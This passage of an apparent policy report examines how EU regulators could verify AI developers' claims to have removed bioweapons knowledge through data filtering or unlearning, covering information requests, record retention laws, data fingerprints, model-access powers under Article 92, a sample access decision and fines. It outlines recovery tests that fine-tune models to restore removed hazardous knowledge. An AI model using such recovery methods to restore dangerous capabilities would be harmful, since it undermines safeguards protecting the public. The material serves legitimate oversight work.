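| How did the model score with refusals and product filters off? | Code, Measure 7.3 and Appendix 3.4 | Scores on named versions of each test, with the score for guessing |
| What happened when you tried to train the knowledge back? | Code, Measure 5.1 and Appendices 3.2 and 3.3 | Steps, examples, type of text, number of settings tried, and the best result |
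| Which model did you compare it with? | Article 91, additional information | An unfiltered twin, or reasons for choosing a model of similar ability |
| Which outside evaluators tested the claim, and could they fine-tune the model? | Code, Measures 7.3 and 7.4 | Their reports, and the time and access they had |
| Which duties or safeguards did you reduce because of the claim? | Article 52; Code, Measures 7.2 and 7.3 | Any "similarly safe" justification, with the scores behind it |
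| What finding would make you withdraw the claim? | Code, Measure 7.2 | A stated score or test result |

The same list works for unlearning with small changes. The questions about documents become questions about the text the developer used for unlearning, and the comparison model becomes the checkpoint from before unlearning.

The request should ask for existing records, such as filter logs and evaluation reports, as well as a written explanation. An explanation that a legal team drafts months later is weaker evidence than a log from the training run. The request should also ask the developer to write "none" where a test or record doesn't exist, so that nobody can mistake an omission for an answer. For documents that a filter missed, counts and categories are enough. A full set of the papers that a bioweapons filter missed would be hazardous, and the AI Office would have to keep it secure.

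## Checking that the training records still exist

An information request can only produce records that the developer still has. A developer filters its data before pretraining begins, often many months before release, and a regulator may not ask about the filter until years later. None of the AI-specific rules in the EU, California, New York or Illinois clearly requires a developer to keep the documents it removed, the filter that removed them, or the checkpoint from before unlearning. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, warns that information relevant to a serious incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a developer learns of the incident. Evidence for a removal claim can be lost in the same way.

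### What a later check needs

A checker who wants to test a removal claim after the fact needs five kinds of evidence:

- The training data before and after filtering, or at least a fingerprint of each version. Without them, nobody can confirm how much the filter removed or count what it missed.
- The filter itself, meaning the code, the keyword list or classifier, the version and the threshold. A classifier is a small model that developers retrain and replace, so "our biosecurity filter" may refer to several different filters in one year.
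- Samples of the documents the filter removed and of those that scored just below the threshold. The first group shows what the developer treated as hazardous, and the second shows where the filter may have been too lenient.
- The checkpoints from just before and just after unlearning.
- Evaluation logs with the questions, the model's full answers and the settings. A score alone doesn't show whether the model answered wrongly, refused or produced nonsense.

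A developer that has lost its filter's output but kept the data and the code can run the filter again. If it has lost the original data, it can download the same version of Common Crawl, but it may not be able to get the same licensed archives or its own old crawls. A checkpoint from before unlearning is the hardest to replace, because nobody can reconstruct it from the unlearned model. Without it, the checker can't make the comparison that shows how much of a recovered score comes from new learning.

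### What developers have to keep

The table lists the retention duties that come closest to covering this evidence. It includes the duty for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, only for contrast, since that duty does not apply to general-purpose models as such.

| Rule | What the developer must keep | Period | Data or checkpoints? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53(1)(a) | Up-to-date technical documentation | None stated | No, documents only |
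| AI Act, Article 54 | A copy of that documentation, held by the EU representative of a developer based outside the EU | 10 years after the model goes on the market | No, documents only |
| AI Act, Article 18 (high-risk systems) | Technical documentation, quality-management records and certificates | 10 years after the system goes on the market | No, documents only |
| Code of Practice, transparency chapter, Measure 1.1 | Earlier versions of the model documentation | 10 years after the model goes on the market | No, documents only |
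| Code of Practice, safety chapter, Measure 10.1 | Descriptions of the architecture, evaluations and safety mitigations | At least 10 years after the model goes on the market | No, documents only |
| Code of Practice, safety chapter, Measure 9.4 | Documentation on serious incidents | At least 5 years from the document or the incident, whichever is later | No, documents only |
| California, SB 53 | Information the developer redacted from its published safety documents | 5 years | No, only what the redacted passages contained |
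| New York, RAISE Act as amended (from 1 January 2027) | The same | 5 years | No, only what the redacted passages contained |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same, plus the unredacted report of the yearly outside audit | 5 years for redacted information; for the audit report, as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years | No, documents only |

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers to keep their documentation up to date, but a developer could do that by overwriting last year's version. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* closes this gap for its signatories by requiring them to keep previous versions. Article 54 also helps, because it requires a developer's representative to keep a copy. But a developer based in the EU needs no representative, and nor does a developer of an open-weight model that meets the Act's conditions for free and open-source release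 and has no systemic risk. The Act itself does not require those developers to keep documentation for ten years.

Measure 10.1 comes closest to what a checker needs because it covers both evaluations and mitigations, but it calls only for "a detailed description" of each. A developer could describe a filter and its tests in detail, then delete the filter and the test logs, without obviously breaching the measure. The measure also requires signatories to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment, but this requirement comes after the sentence that sets the ten-year period, so it is unclear whether the period applies to those records.

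A checker's one counterargument is that the Code requires evaluations to be reproducible. Its glossary suggests that a developer can show reproducibility by giving the AI Office its evaluation data, code and methods. A signatory that deleted all of those would need other evidence, such as an outside group's successful repeat of the test.

The US state laws protect even less. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer that redacts part of a published safety document must keep the redacted information for five years. Section 1421 of New York's business law, published as the New York State Legislature's *Transparency requirements* (2026), has the same clause. If a developer publishes a summary of its filter tests and redacts the error rate, it must keep the error rate, but not the logs behind it. If it redacts nothing, or never mentions the filter, the clause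 doesn't require it to keep anything about the filter. Neither law specifies when the five years begin, though the date of publication is the natural reading.

Older summaries of New York's RAISE Act can mislead on record retention because they describe a version that was repealed before it took effect. That version, which the governor signed in December 2025, required developers to keep an unredacted safety protocol for as long as the model was deployed plus five years, and Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use* still lists this requirement. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law* reports that the duty also covered testing records, which would have been useful for checking a removal claim. The governor signed the repealing amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

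The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, the enacted form of SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The audit report, which could remain after other records are deleted, must describe the auditor's method and the kind of information it reviewed. The developer may forbid the auditor to copy, keep or remove materials. If the developer did so and later deleted filter logs that the auditor had examined, the report would be the only remaining record of them.

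The lists of violations that carry civil penalties in Illinois and under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also omit failure to keep records. Both lists do include failure to follow the developer's own published safety framework. If a developer promises in its framework to keep its filter logs, the attorney general can therefore enforce that promise, although neither law requires the developer to make it.

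### Whether the records outlast the Commission's time limit

Under Article 10 of its implementing regulation, the European Commission has five years to fine a developer, counted from the day of the breach. If the breach continues, the five years start on the day it stops. Several investigative steps restart the clock, including a request for documents, a request for access to the model, an invitation to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings. The restarts cannot push the limit past ten years, except that time spent in proceedings before the EU's Court of Justice doesn't count. (A separate five-year limit applies to collecting a fine once it is final.)

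If a developer puts a model on the EU market on 1 September 2026 with incomplete documentation and ends the breach by withdrawing the model four years later, the Commission has until 1 September 2035 to impose a fine. An information request sent on 1 June 2034 would extend that deadline to 1 June 2039, and further steps could extend it to 1 September 2040 at the latest. A signatory's duty to keep the documentation, however, ends on 1 September 2036, ten years after the model went on the market. For up to four years after that date, the Commission could still fine the developer for the breach, even though the developer was free to destroy the documentation.

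The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) set a longer retention period. It required developers to keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after *withdrawing* the model, which would have covered exactly the whole period in the example.

For a single act, such as a misleading reply to the Commission in March 2027, the ordinary limitation period ends in March 2032, well within the ten years for which documents must be kept. A case could outlast those ten years only if the Commission restarted the limitation period, and by then it should have its own copies of whatever it requested. The five-year retention period for serious-incident records is tighter because it leaves no margin if the limitation period restarts.

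Data and checkpoints are a more serious problem because no retention period applies to them. On the day of release, a developer could delete the checkpoint from before unlearning and still comply with every duty in the table, provided its descriptions were accurate. The Commission may reopen a case that it closed on incomplete or misleading information, but it would then have to rely on whatever the developer had kept.

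### The cost of keeping the evidence

A developer might reply that it cannot store everything, but for text models the sums are modest. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 TB,

so twenty checkpoints take 40 TB. A check on unlearning needs only two of them, or 4 TB.

These figures leave out the optimiser state, the running totals that the training software keeps for each weight to decide how far to adjust it. A common method keeps two per weight, which at four bytes each add 8 TB to every checkpoint, so twenty complete checkpoints would take 200 TB. A recovery test doesn't need the optimiser state, because fine-tuning can start with a fresh one. Only resuming the original training run exactly where it stopped requires the saved state.

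The training text takes up about as much storage as the weights. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens, where the largest size band in the EU's training summary template begins, takes up 40 TB before compression at roughly four bytes per token. If the filter had removed 8% of the original text, storing the removed text would add about 3.5 TB. Together with twenty checkpoints without optimiser state, this comes to about 84 TB. At $20 per terabyte per month, storage would cost about $20,000 a year, or $200,000 over ten years. The *Deep Ignorance* team's computing contract, for much smaller models, was worth more than twice that ten-year total.

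Images, audio, video and raw web pages take up far more space than extracted text, so a developer could fairly object to storing every file it ever collected. It would have less reason to object to keeping the 3.5 TB that the filter removed, or the two checkpoints from just before and just after unlearning.

### Reasons to delete

Developers have better reasons than cost for deleting training records, including legal ones. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, lets companies keep personal data only for as long as they need it, and web text is full of names, addresses and old forum posts. People can also ask a company to erase their data. The GDPR makes an exception where another law requires the company to keep the data, but developers can't easily rely on it because no AI law requires them to keep a training corpus. A second exception, for data needed in legal claims, helps more once they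 expect a dispute.

Regulators sometimes order deletion themselves. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition models it had built from its users' pictures.

Copyright law also gives developers reason to delete training data. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rightsholder has opted out, but they may keep the copies only as long as the mining requires. A developer could argue that checking the finished model is part of the same purpose, but a publisher would answer that the mining ended when the training did. Settlements can also require developers to destroy data, as when Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay book authors $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated libraries it had downloaded.

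Security is the most awkward reason for deleting training records, because the most useful evidence is also the most dangerous. The documents that a good biology filter removes could help someone plan an attack, and the checkpoint from before unlearning still has the hazardous knowledge. Destroying both makes a theft less harmful but also destroys the proof that the developer's removal method worked, and an outsider can't tell which the developer intended.

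The conflict is easier to manage if the developer keeps less data and stores it more securely. It could encrypt the removed documents, hold them offline and give part of the key to an outside body, so that neither could open them alone. For personal data, it could delete the corpus but keep fingerprints, counts and a small sample chosen by the checker.

### Court orders to preserve evidence

Copyright lawsuits against AI developers show what can happen when training data no longer exists. In lawsuits brought by book authors, OpenAI disclosed that it had deleted "books1" and "books2", two collections of books it had used to train GPT-3. OpenAI said it deleted them in 2022 because it no longer used them. The authors suspected another motive. Because nobody could examine the data itself, the two sides were still fighting in late 2025 over OpenAI's internal messages about why it was deleted.

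Evidence can also disappear during an inspection. In November 2024, lawyers for The New York Times and the Daily News told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased search results from a machine on which the lawyers had spent more than 150 hours examining training data. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but not the folder structure and file names. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a change to the machine's settings that the lawyers had asked for.

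The strongest order came in the same litigation on 13 May 2025, when a federal magistrate judge in New York told OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to erase. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises. The order lasted until late September and didn't cover business customers with zero-retention agreements. It applied only from the day the judge made it, and it couldn't restore anything that OpenAI had already deleted.

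An official who checks a removal claim usually acts without a court's backing. Neither the AI Act nor the Commission's implementing regulation contains an express power to freeze evidence. The regulation allows interim measures before proceedings open, and a lawyer could argue that these include an order to keep a checkpoint. But the Commission would have to show an apparent breach of the Act and urgency due to a risk of serious damage. At the start of an inquiry, it may have only a vague claim about "safety filtering".

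As a practical substitute, the Commission can send an early information request for a list of the filter versions, datasets, checkpoints and logs that the developer still holds, with a hash and a planned deletion date for each. The letter can also ask the developer to suspend deletion of the listed items, citing the Act's general duty to cooperate with the Commission. If a listed checkpoint then disappears, the developer will have to explain the loss and can no longer blame it on routine deletion.

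### Fingerprints of the data

A developer that can't or won't keep its whole corpus can still make a tamper-evident record of the contents with little effort. It computes a hash of each document, then hashes those hashes together in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains. The result is a Merkle tree. The final hash is 32 bytes long under the most common standard, and changing one letter in one document changes it completely. The developer publishes that hash, or deposits it with a regulator, before training starts.

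Years later, the developer can prove that a given document was in the corpus by showing the document and the few hashes that connect it to the top of the tree. For example, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, at 1,000 tokens per document, has 10 billion documents. Its tree has 34 levels, so a proof needs 34 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 1,088 bytes. The hashes of all the individual documents take up 320 GB, less than a hundredth of the space the text needs.

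Fingerprints of the corpus before and after filtering would let a checker confirm that the documents the developer produces are the ones it committed to. The checker picks document numbers at random after the developer has committed, so the developer can't choose which documents are checked, and then looks for hazardous text among the documents the filter kept. If 3,000 random documents contain nothing hazardous, the checker can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are hazardous, but in a corpus of 10 billion that still allows for almost 10 million. It is better to sample from biology and chemistry sources, or from documents that scored just below the filter's threshold.

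A hash also can't restore a deleted document, so the developer still has to keep whatever the checker might want to read. And a hash doesn't show that the developer trained the model on the data it committed to. To test that, a checker would have to rerun the training between two saved checkpoints and see whether the result matches. This requires the optimiser state as well as the data. If the developer saved only twenty evenly spaced checkpoints, the checker would have to repeat about a twentieth of the entire run, which is far too much computation for a leading model. Developers would need to save some checkpoints closer together.

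A commitment made after a dispute begins is much weaker evidence, because the developer could have changed the corpus first. Making a dated commitment before training costs almost nothing.

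## Obtaining access to the model under the EU AI Act

A developer that has lost its filter logs probably still has the model, and a recovery test on the model is better evidence than any log. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to open its model for evaluation. Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 sets detailed rules for these evaluations and entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

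### From a reply to an access decision

Article 92 of the AI Act gives the European Commission two grounds for evaluating a model. One is to assess whether a developer complies with the Act "where the information gathered pursuant to Article 91 is insufficient". This ground covers every general-purpose AI model, but the Commission must have asked for information first. If a developer replies that it never tried to train the removed knowledge back into the model, the Commission has a good case for testing the model itself. The developer could object that its reply was complete, and that the Commission can already decide whether such limited testing breaches Article 55. But Article 55 also requires developers to mitigate the risk, and the reply doesn't show whether the unlearning worked.

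The other ground, investigating systemic risks at EU level, covers only models with systemic risk. Article 92 doesn't require a prior information request in these cases. It mentions a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel as a typical trigger, but not as a condition. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority of the panel must approve an alert, which must state the relevant facts and the reasons. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about loss of control and models becoming harder to monitor, but the notice in the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* does not mention an alert.

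CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, wanted the rules to allow access to models only as a last resort. The wording of Article 92 supports that only for the first ground. On either ground, Article 78(2) limits the Commission to data that is strictly necessary for its task, so the Commission should be able to explain why documents would not answer the question.

On either ground, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it evaluates a model. It doesn't need the Board's consent, and Article 92 sets no procedure or deadline for the consultation. Uuk reports that the Board met on 18 November 2026 and expects to meet next in early March. Waiting for a meeting could take months, though Article 92 doesn't require the consultation to happen at one.

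The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue at this stage too, and can use it to learn which checkpoints exist, what the developer calls them and where it stores them.

The next step is the access decision, which, like an information request, must state its legal basis, purpose, deadline and the possible fines, but must also give reasons. The Commission doesn't have to open formal proceedings first. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association quoted in PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026), objected that developers could not contest the terms before complying. The final regulation adds no way to do so. A developer can ask for more time or challenge the decision in the EU courts, but a court challenge does not automatically suspend the decision.

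### What the Commission can demand

Article 2 of the European Commission's implementing regulation lists the kinds of access a decision may require:

- access through an API
- internal access
- source code
- the model's weights
- the infrastructure on which the developer hosts the model
- the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" while interacting with the model

The access that the Commission requests "may include but is not limited to" every level that the developer gives its own employees, so the Commission can ask for more than staff have. Its decision must specify the means, tools, components and conditions of access, and can set minimum speeds so that a slow connection doesn't ruin the test. The access requested must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation.

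The most useful sentence in Article 2 for a recovery test bars "technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation". It should rule out most of the ways hosted fine-tuning can mislead a checker, such as screening out virology examples, capping the number of steps or repeating the unlearning after each run. The word "other" arguably also covers contractual limits, such as terms of service that forbid questions about pathogens. But the constraint has to be material, and a developer could argue that a cap of 500 steps is reasonable. A decision that states the number of steps avoids that dispute.

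The Commission can also have the developer disable logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. This keeps the test questions from the developer. CCIA Europe objected that developers need logs to meet their cybersecurity duty under Article 55(1)(d). The objection is reasonable when the evaluators are using a version without safeguards, because logs may be the only way to notice that someone has stolen an evaluator's password. An access decision can address both concerns by having the developer stop recording the evaluators' prompts and training data but continue recording logins and network traffic. The evaluators should keep their own log of every run, since they will need it to defend their result.

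### Who runs the evaluation

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Article 4 provides three routes. The usual one is a public call for expressions of interest, which the Commission can use to create a standing list and later appoint experts from it without a new procedure. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or use a procurement procedure under the EU's financial rules.

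Under Article 3, the Commission must consider an expert's ties to AI developers, including contracts over at least the previous 12 months with the developer concerned or any other. Experts must declare their interests and maintain appropriate security. The developer can submit reasoned observations about an expert, but the Commission may end the appointment on that basis only if they "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. (The clause refers to observations under paragraph 4, but they are in paragraph 5, evidently a drafting slip.)

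The 12-month rule is a particular problem for removal claims because the people who know how to fine-tune a large model and score it on hazardous biology often work for the developers or test models under contract for them. The rule doesn't disqualify these experts, since the Commission only has to take such contracts into account. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, proposed letting people come straight from industry until August 2028 and tightening the rules after that. The final text has no such phases.

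### What changed after the consultation

The Commission consulted on a draft from 12 March to 9 April 2026. Industry won some procedural safeguards, but the Commission kept almost all of the access it had proposed.

| Point | March draft | What respondents wanted | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff-level access | Included | AI & Partners: only access "necessary and proportionate". CCIA Europe: APIs first, deeper access separately | Kept, as an example in an open list; access must be appropriate to the objectives |
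| Logging | Developer may have to "disable and remove" it | CCIA Europe: delete the power. Uuk: keep it | Developer may have to disable it |
| Versions before safety measures | Not mentioned | Uuk: cover them expressly | Not mentioned |
| Experts' interests | Contracts over the previous 12 months; no declaration | Uuk: public declarations covering three years. CCIA Europe: a formal right to object | At least 12 months; a declaration; developers may submit observations |
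| Experts from the scientific panel | Direct appointment | CCIA Europe: an open procurement process instead | Direct appointment |
| Length of the evaluation | Not set | Uuk: match it to the model's complexity and risk | Not set |

### Whether the power covers a recovery test

Article 92 and the implementing regulation do not mention fine-tuning, checkpoints or training data, and no court has interpreted either text. Four questions matter for verifying a removal claim.

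Fine-tuning is probably covered. Article 2 names the weights, and anyone who holds the weights can train the model further. The developer's own researchers fine-tune models routinely, so staff-level access would also include it. A developer could argue that "system state during interaction" means temporary things, such as settings and activations, and not permanent changes to the weights. It could also argue that the Commission may evaluate only "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and that a fine-tuned model is a different one. Neither argument is convincing, because the evaluators change only a copy, and do so to learn what the original contains. The developer has a better case if the Commission wants the developer to run the training jobs, since a duty to give access isn't obviously a duty to do the work. The Commission can avoid that argument by having its own experts run the jobs.

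Access to the checkpoint from before unlearning is more doubtful. A developer can argue that "the model concerned" is the one it put on the market, that it never offered the earlier checkpoint to anyone, and that the Commission didn't name versions from before safety measures even though Uuk asked it to. But Article 2(4) requires access to "all the elements" of the model that the evaluation needs, and without the earlier checkpoint nobody can tell how much the unlearning removed. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models also treat a developer's work on a model after the main pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. And the list in Article 2 is open, so leaving something out doesn't exclude it. The Commission has the stronger argument, but a careful decision should explain why the test can't work without the checkpoint.

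The guidelines don't help with an unfiltered twin, which comes from a separate pretraining run and so is probably a separate model. If the developer trained a twin for research, the Commission can ask for its scores under Article 91. If not, the evaluators can use an open-weight model of similar ability, which they can download without permission.

The training corpus and the filter fit Article 91 better than Article 92, because Article 92(3) gives access to the model, not to the corpus. One could argue for Article 92 because it mentions source code, which might include the filter's code, and because developers' staff can usually read the corpus. But the article mentions source code as a means of access to the model, and a virology classifier that ran before training is hard to describe that way. An official who needs the model as well as these materials should send an information request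 for the filter, its logs and a sample of documents alongside the access decision, so that a dispute over one doesn't hold up the other.

An agreement OpenAI announced in November 2026 makes it harder for developers to argue that handing over a checkpoint is impractical or too dangerous. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI would give four private evaluators, including Apollo Research, access to checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. That access is voluntary and concerns whether models behave as intended, so it doesn't settle what Article 92 means.

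The AI Act mostly does not cover models that are not on the EU market. Lawyers quoted in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, point to the Act's exemption for research and testing before release. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that this exemption does not extend to tests under real-world conditions. Even under the Commission's broader interpretation, the Act covers a model in testing only if it escapes and affects the EU market, so a false claim to have removed a capability would not be enough.

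A limited release is harder to classify. Anthropic has supplied Mythos 5, a model with advanced hacking abilities, only to approved partners. Supplying it commercially to even a few European customers could count as placing it on the market, while lending it to a public agency for testing might not. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier promised in May 2026 that the Commission, once its powers began, would "ensure to receive, if needed," access to Anthropic's Mythos model. He evidently expected those powers to cover the model, but the Commission has not had to defend that view.

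### A sample access decision

The decision below is for an invented developer. Its 400-billion-weight model, Model M, has been on the EU market since September 2026, and the developer claims that unlearning removed the model's knowledge of dangerous viruses.

1. *Grounds.* The Commission adopts this decision under Article 92(1)(a) and (3) of the AI Act, after consulting the Board. In reply to an information request, the provider stated that it had not tried to restore the removed knowledge by fine-tuning. The Commission therefore cannot assess whether the provider has mitigated the risk as Article 55 requires.
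2. *Objective.* The evaluation will measure how much of the removed knowledge returns within 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, compared with the same model before unlearning.
3. *Versions.* The provider shall give access to (a) the version on the market, (b) that version without refusal training, and (c) the last checkpoint saved before unlearning. It shall state the hash of each and shall not alter them during the evaluation.
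4. *Means.* The provider shall make the weights of all three versions available in an isolated environment on its own infrastructure. The experts may run their own training code there, save copies, and read activations and log-probabilities. They shall not take weights out of the environment. The provider shall also give them ordinary API access to version (a).
5. *Conditions.* The provider shall not screen or drop training examples, limit the number of steps, or reapply unlearning.
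6. *Compute.* The provider shall reserve 64 Nvidia H200 chips, or equivalent, for the experts' sole use.
7. *Logging.* The provider shall disable any record of the experts' training text, questions and results. It may record logins and network traffic.
8. *Time limit.* The provider shall open access within 15 working days of notification and keep it open for 28 days after the first successful test run.
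9. *Fines.* If the provider fails to give access, the Commission may fine it under Article 101.

In this design, the weights never leave the developer's building, which removes much of the security objection. The experts can compute the hashes themselves, and they can check that the weights match the product by sending the same questions to the public API and to version (a). Versions (b) and (c) then get identical fine-tuning.

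The figure for compute comes from the *Deep Ignorance* team's longest run, which took about 34 chip-hours for a model of 6.9 billion weights. If the cost rises in proportion to size, the same run on Model M takes about 34 × 400 / 6.9, or roughly 2,000 chip-hours. The plan is:

- 40 settings at 500 steps on two versions: 80 runs × 100 = 8,000 chip-hours
- the three best settings at 10,000 steps on two versions: 6 runs × 2,000 = 12,000 chip-hours
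- harmless text at 10,000 steps on two versions: 2 runs × 2,000 = 4,000 chip-hours

The total is 24,000 chip-hours. Sixty-four chips provide about 43,000 in 28 days, which leaves room for scoring, failed runs and the overhead of splitting a large model across many chips. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, reserving them for that period costs about $129,000. Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation specifies who pays. A developer could argue that access to its hosting infrastructure means access to machines it already runs, not a month of reserved chips, so the Commission should be ready to pay.

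Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026) argues that access alone is not enough, because developers still choose what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. The objective is specific because a decision that fixes the number of steps and the comparison model takes both choices away from the developer.

For a claim based on filtering, an open-weight model of similar ability replaces version (c). The text that the developer filtered out or used for unlearning needs a separate request under Article 91.

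### Access in practice

By December 2026, no access decision under Article 92 had become public, though the Commission may have adopted one without announcing it, since the implementing regulation doesn't require publication. In November, in the open letter that Uuk describes, the civil society groups were still urging the Commission to move from information requests to evaluations.

The access EU bodies got in 2026 came by agreement. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had far-reaching hacking abilities and released a preview to a small group of mainly American companies. The Commission tried for weeks to get access without success, The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported in May. By then the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs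 OpenAI and Anthropic*, and only the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model directly. Regnier avoided the question of whether the Commission had formally requested access.

OpenAI had meanwhile offered the Commission its own cyber model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, without being pressed. The Commission welcomed the offer before deciding which body would use the model. Regnier named the AI Office, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the Commission's digital department as candidates but gave no details of how they would keep it secure.

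The talks with Anthropic took longer. At the start of June, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that ENISA would join Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected testers (*Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026). The two sides still had to agree on terms and a secure way to connect, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. On 10 September, Regnier confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026).

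That was five months after Anthropic's announcement. ENISA had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The Commission has not disclosed whether its new powers, which began in August, influenced Anthropic. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has disclosed which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA was testing. Techzine reported that ENISA did not have the newer version, 5.1.

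These arrangements are a poor precedent for testing a removal claim. The job of ENISA, a cybersecurity agency, was to see what the models can do to computer systems. None of the accounts mentions fine-tuning, weights or earlier checkpoints. A decision like the sample above would require far more access than either company is known to have given an EU body.

An American developer may also face limits set by its own government. In June, the US Department of Commerce sent Anthropic an export-control directive within days of the company's release of Fable 5, a less powerful model than Mythos 5, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The sample decision keeps the weights on the developer's infrastructure, which may make such a conflict less likely, but foreign experts working with a controlled model could still raise export-control questions.

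### Whether the AI Office could run the test

The Next Web reported that the AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36. Before the enforcement powers took effect, Christoph (2026) noted in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the unit responsible for models with systemic risk was small, and that the pool of independent evaluators qualified to test leading models was even smaller. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

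Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, is the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, and the European Commission lists model testing and evaluation among the subjects he will support. The Commission can also appoint evaluators from the 60-member scientific panel without a public call. Most panel members work in universities, though, and serve in a personal capacity, so they would have to fit a month of full-time testing around other jobs.

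Verifying that a developer has removed a model's biological weapons capabilities requires engineers who can fine-tune a very large model on dozens of chips and virologists who can write questions the developer has never seen. These experts rarely work together. If the Commission looks for them only after a developer has given an unsatisfactory reply, recruitment could take longer than the test. A standing list under Article 4 would shorten the wait, provided the call for experts covered both fields.

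According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. These teams would already know which checkpoints exist and how the developer's systems work, but they would depend on the company's goodwill unless the law gave them a right to be there.

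## What the Commission can do if the developer refuses, misleads or fails the test

Under the AI Act, a developer can be punished for refusing or stalling when the Commission asks for documents or access, and for giving false or incomplete answers, even if it has broken no other rule. It is harder for the Commission to act when a developer cooperates fully but the test recovers knowledge the developer claimed to have removed. No rule forbids a model from containing knowledge of virology, so the Commission has to find a breach of some other rule.

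| Outcome | Breach | Remedies besides a fine |
|---|---|---|
| Developer refuses, delays or obstructs access | Article 101(1)(d) | Restriction or withdrawal of the model; interim measures in urgent cases |
| Developer leaves an information request unanswered, or answers it falsely or incompletely | Article 101(1)(b) | Reopening a case that the Commission closed on the strength of the answer |
| Test contradicts the removal claim | Article 55 or 53, or Article 101(1)(b) if the developer repeated the claim in a reply | Mitigation measures, binding commitments, restriction, withdrawal or recall |

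### How large a fine can be

Published accounts differ on the maximum fine. Christoph, writing in Lawfare in May 2026, gives a lower cap of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for developers that fail to answer information requests or deny access. An August alert from the law firm Wilson Sonsini gives only one cap, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Article 101* page, consolidated to 27 July 2026, supports the single cap. It applies the cap to all four breaches it lists: infringing the Act, failing to answer a request properly, ignoring a measure requested under Article 93, and failing to give access. The lower figures come from Article 99(5), which covers false information given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify AI systems, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The amended Act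 extends that paragraph to replies about AI systems that the AI Office supervises, but not to replies about models. Officials need the correct cap when drafting a request under Article 91, because the request must state the fines.

The two limbs of the cap meet where 3% of turnover equals €15 million:

€15 million / 0.03 = €500 million.

Below that turnover, the maximum fine is €15 million. Above it, the maximum rises with turnover, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion faces at most €600 million. Under the Lawfare figures, its maximum for refusing access would be €200 million. Article 99 limits small companies to the lower of the two amounts, but only for fines under that article. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million could therefore in theory face a fine larger than its annual sales, though the proportionality requirement makes that unlikely.

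Article 101 does not specify whose turnover determines the 3% cap on fines. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* interprets it as the whole group's, which would greatly raise the cap for an AI laboratory inside a conglomerate. Christoph calculates that 3% of Alphabet's turnover would exceed €9 billion. Article 101 also refers to "the preceding financial year" without specifying what the year precedes. In EU competition law, it is the year before the decision. For a developer whose turnover grew from €7 billion to €20 billion in a year, using the later year would raise the cap from €210 million to €600 million.

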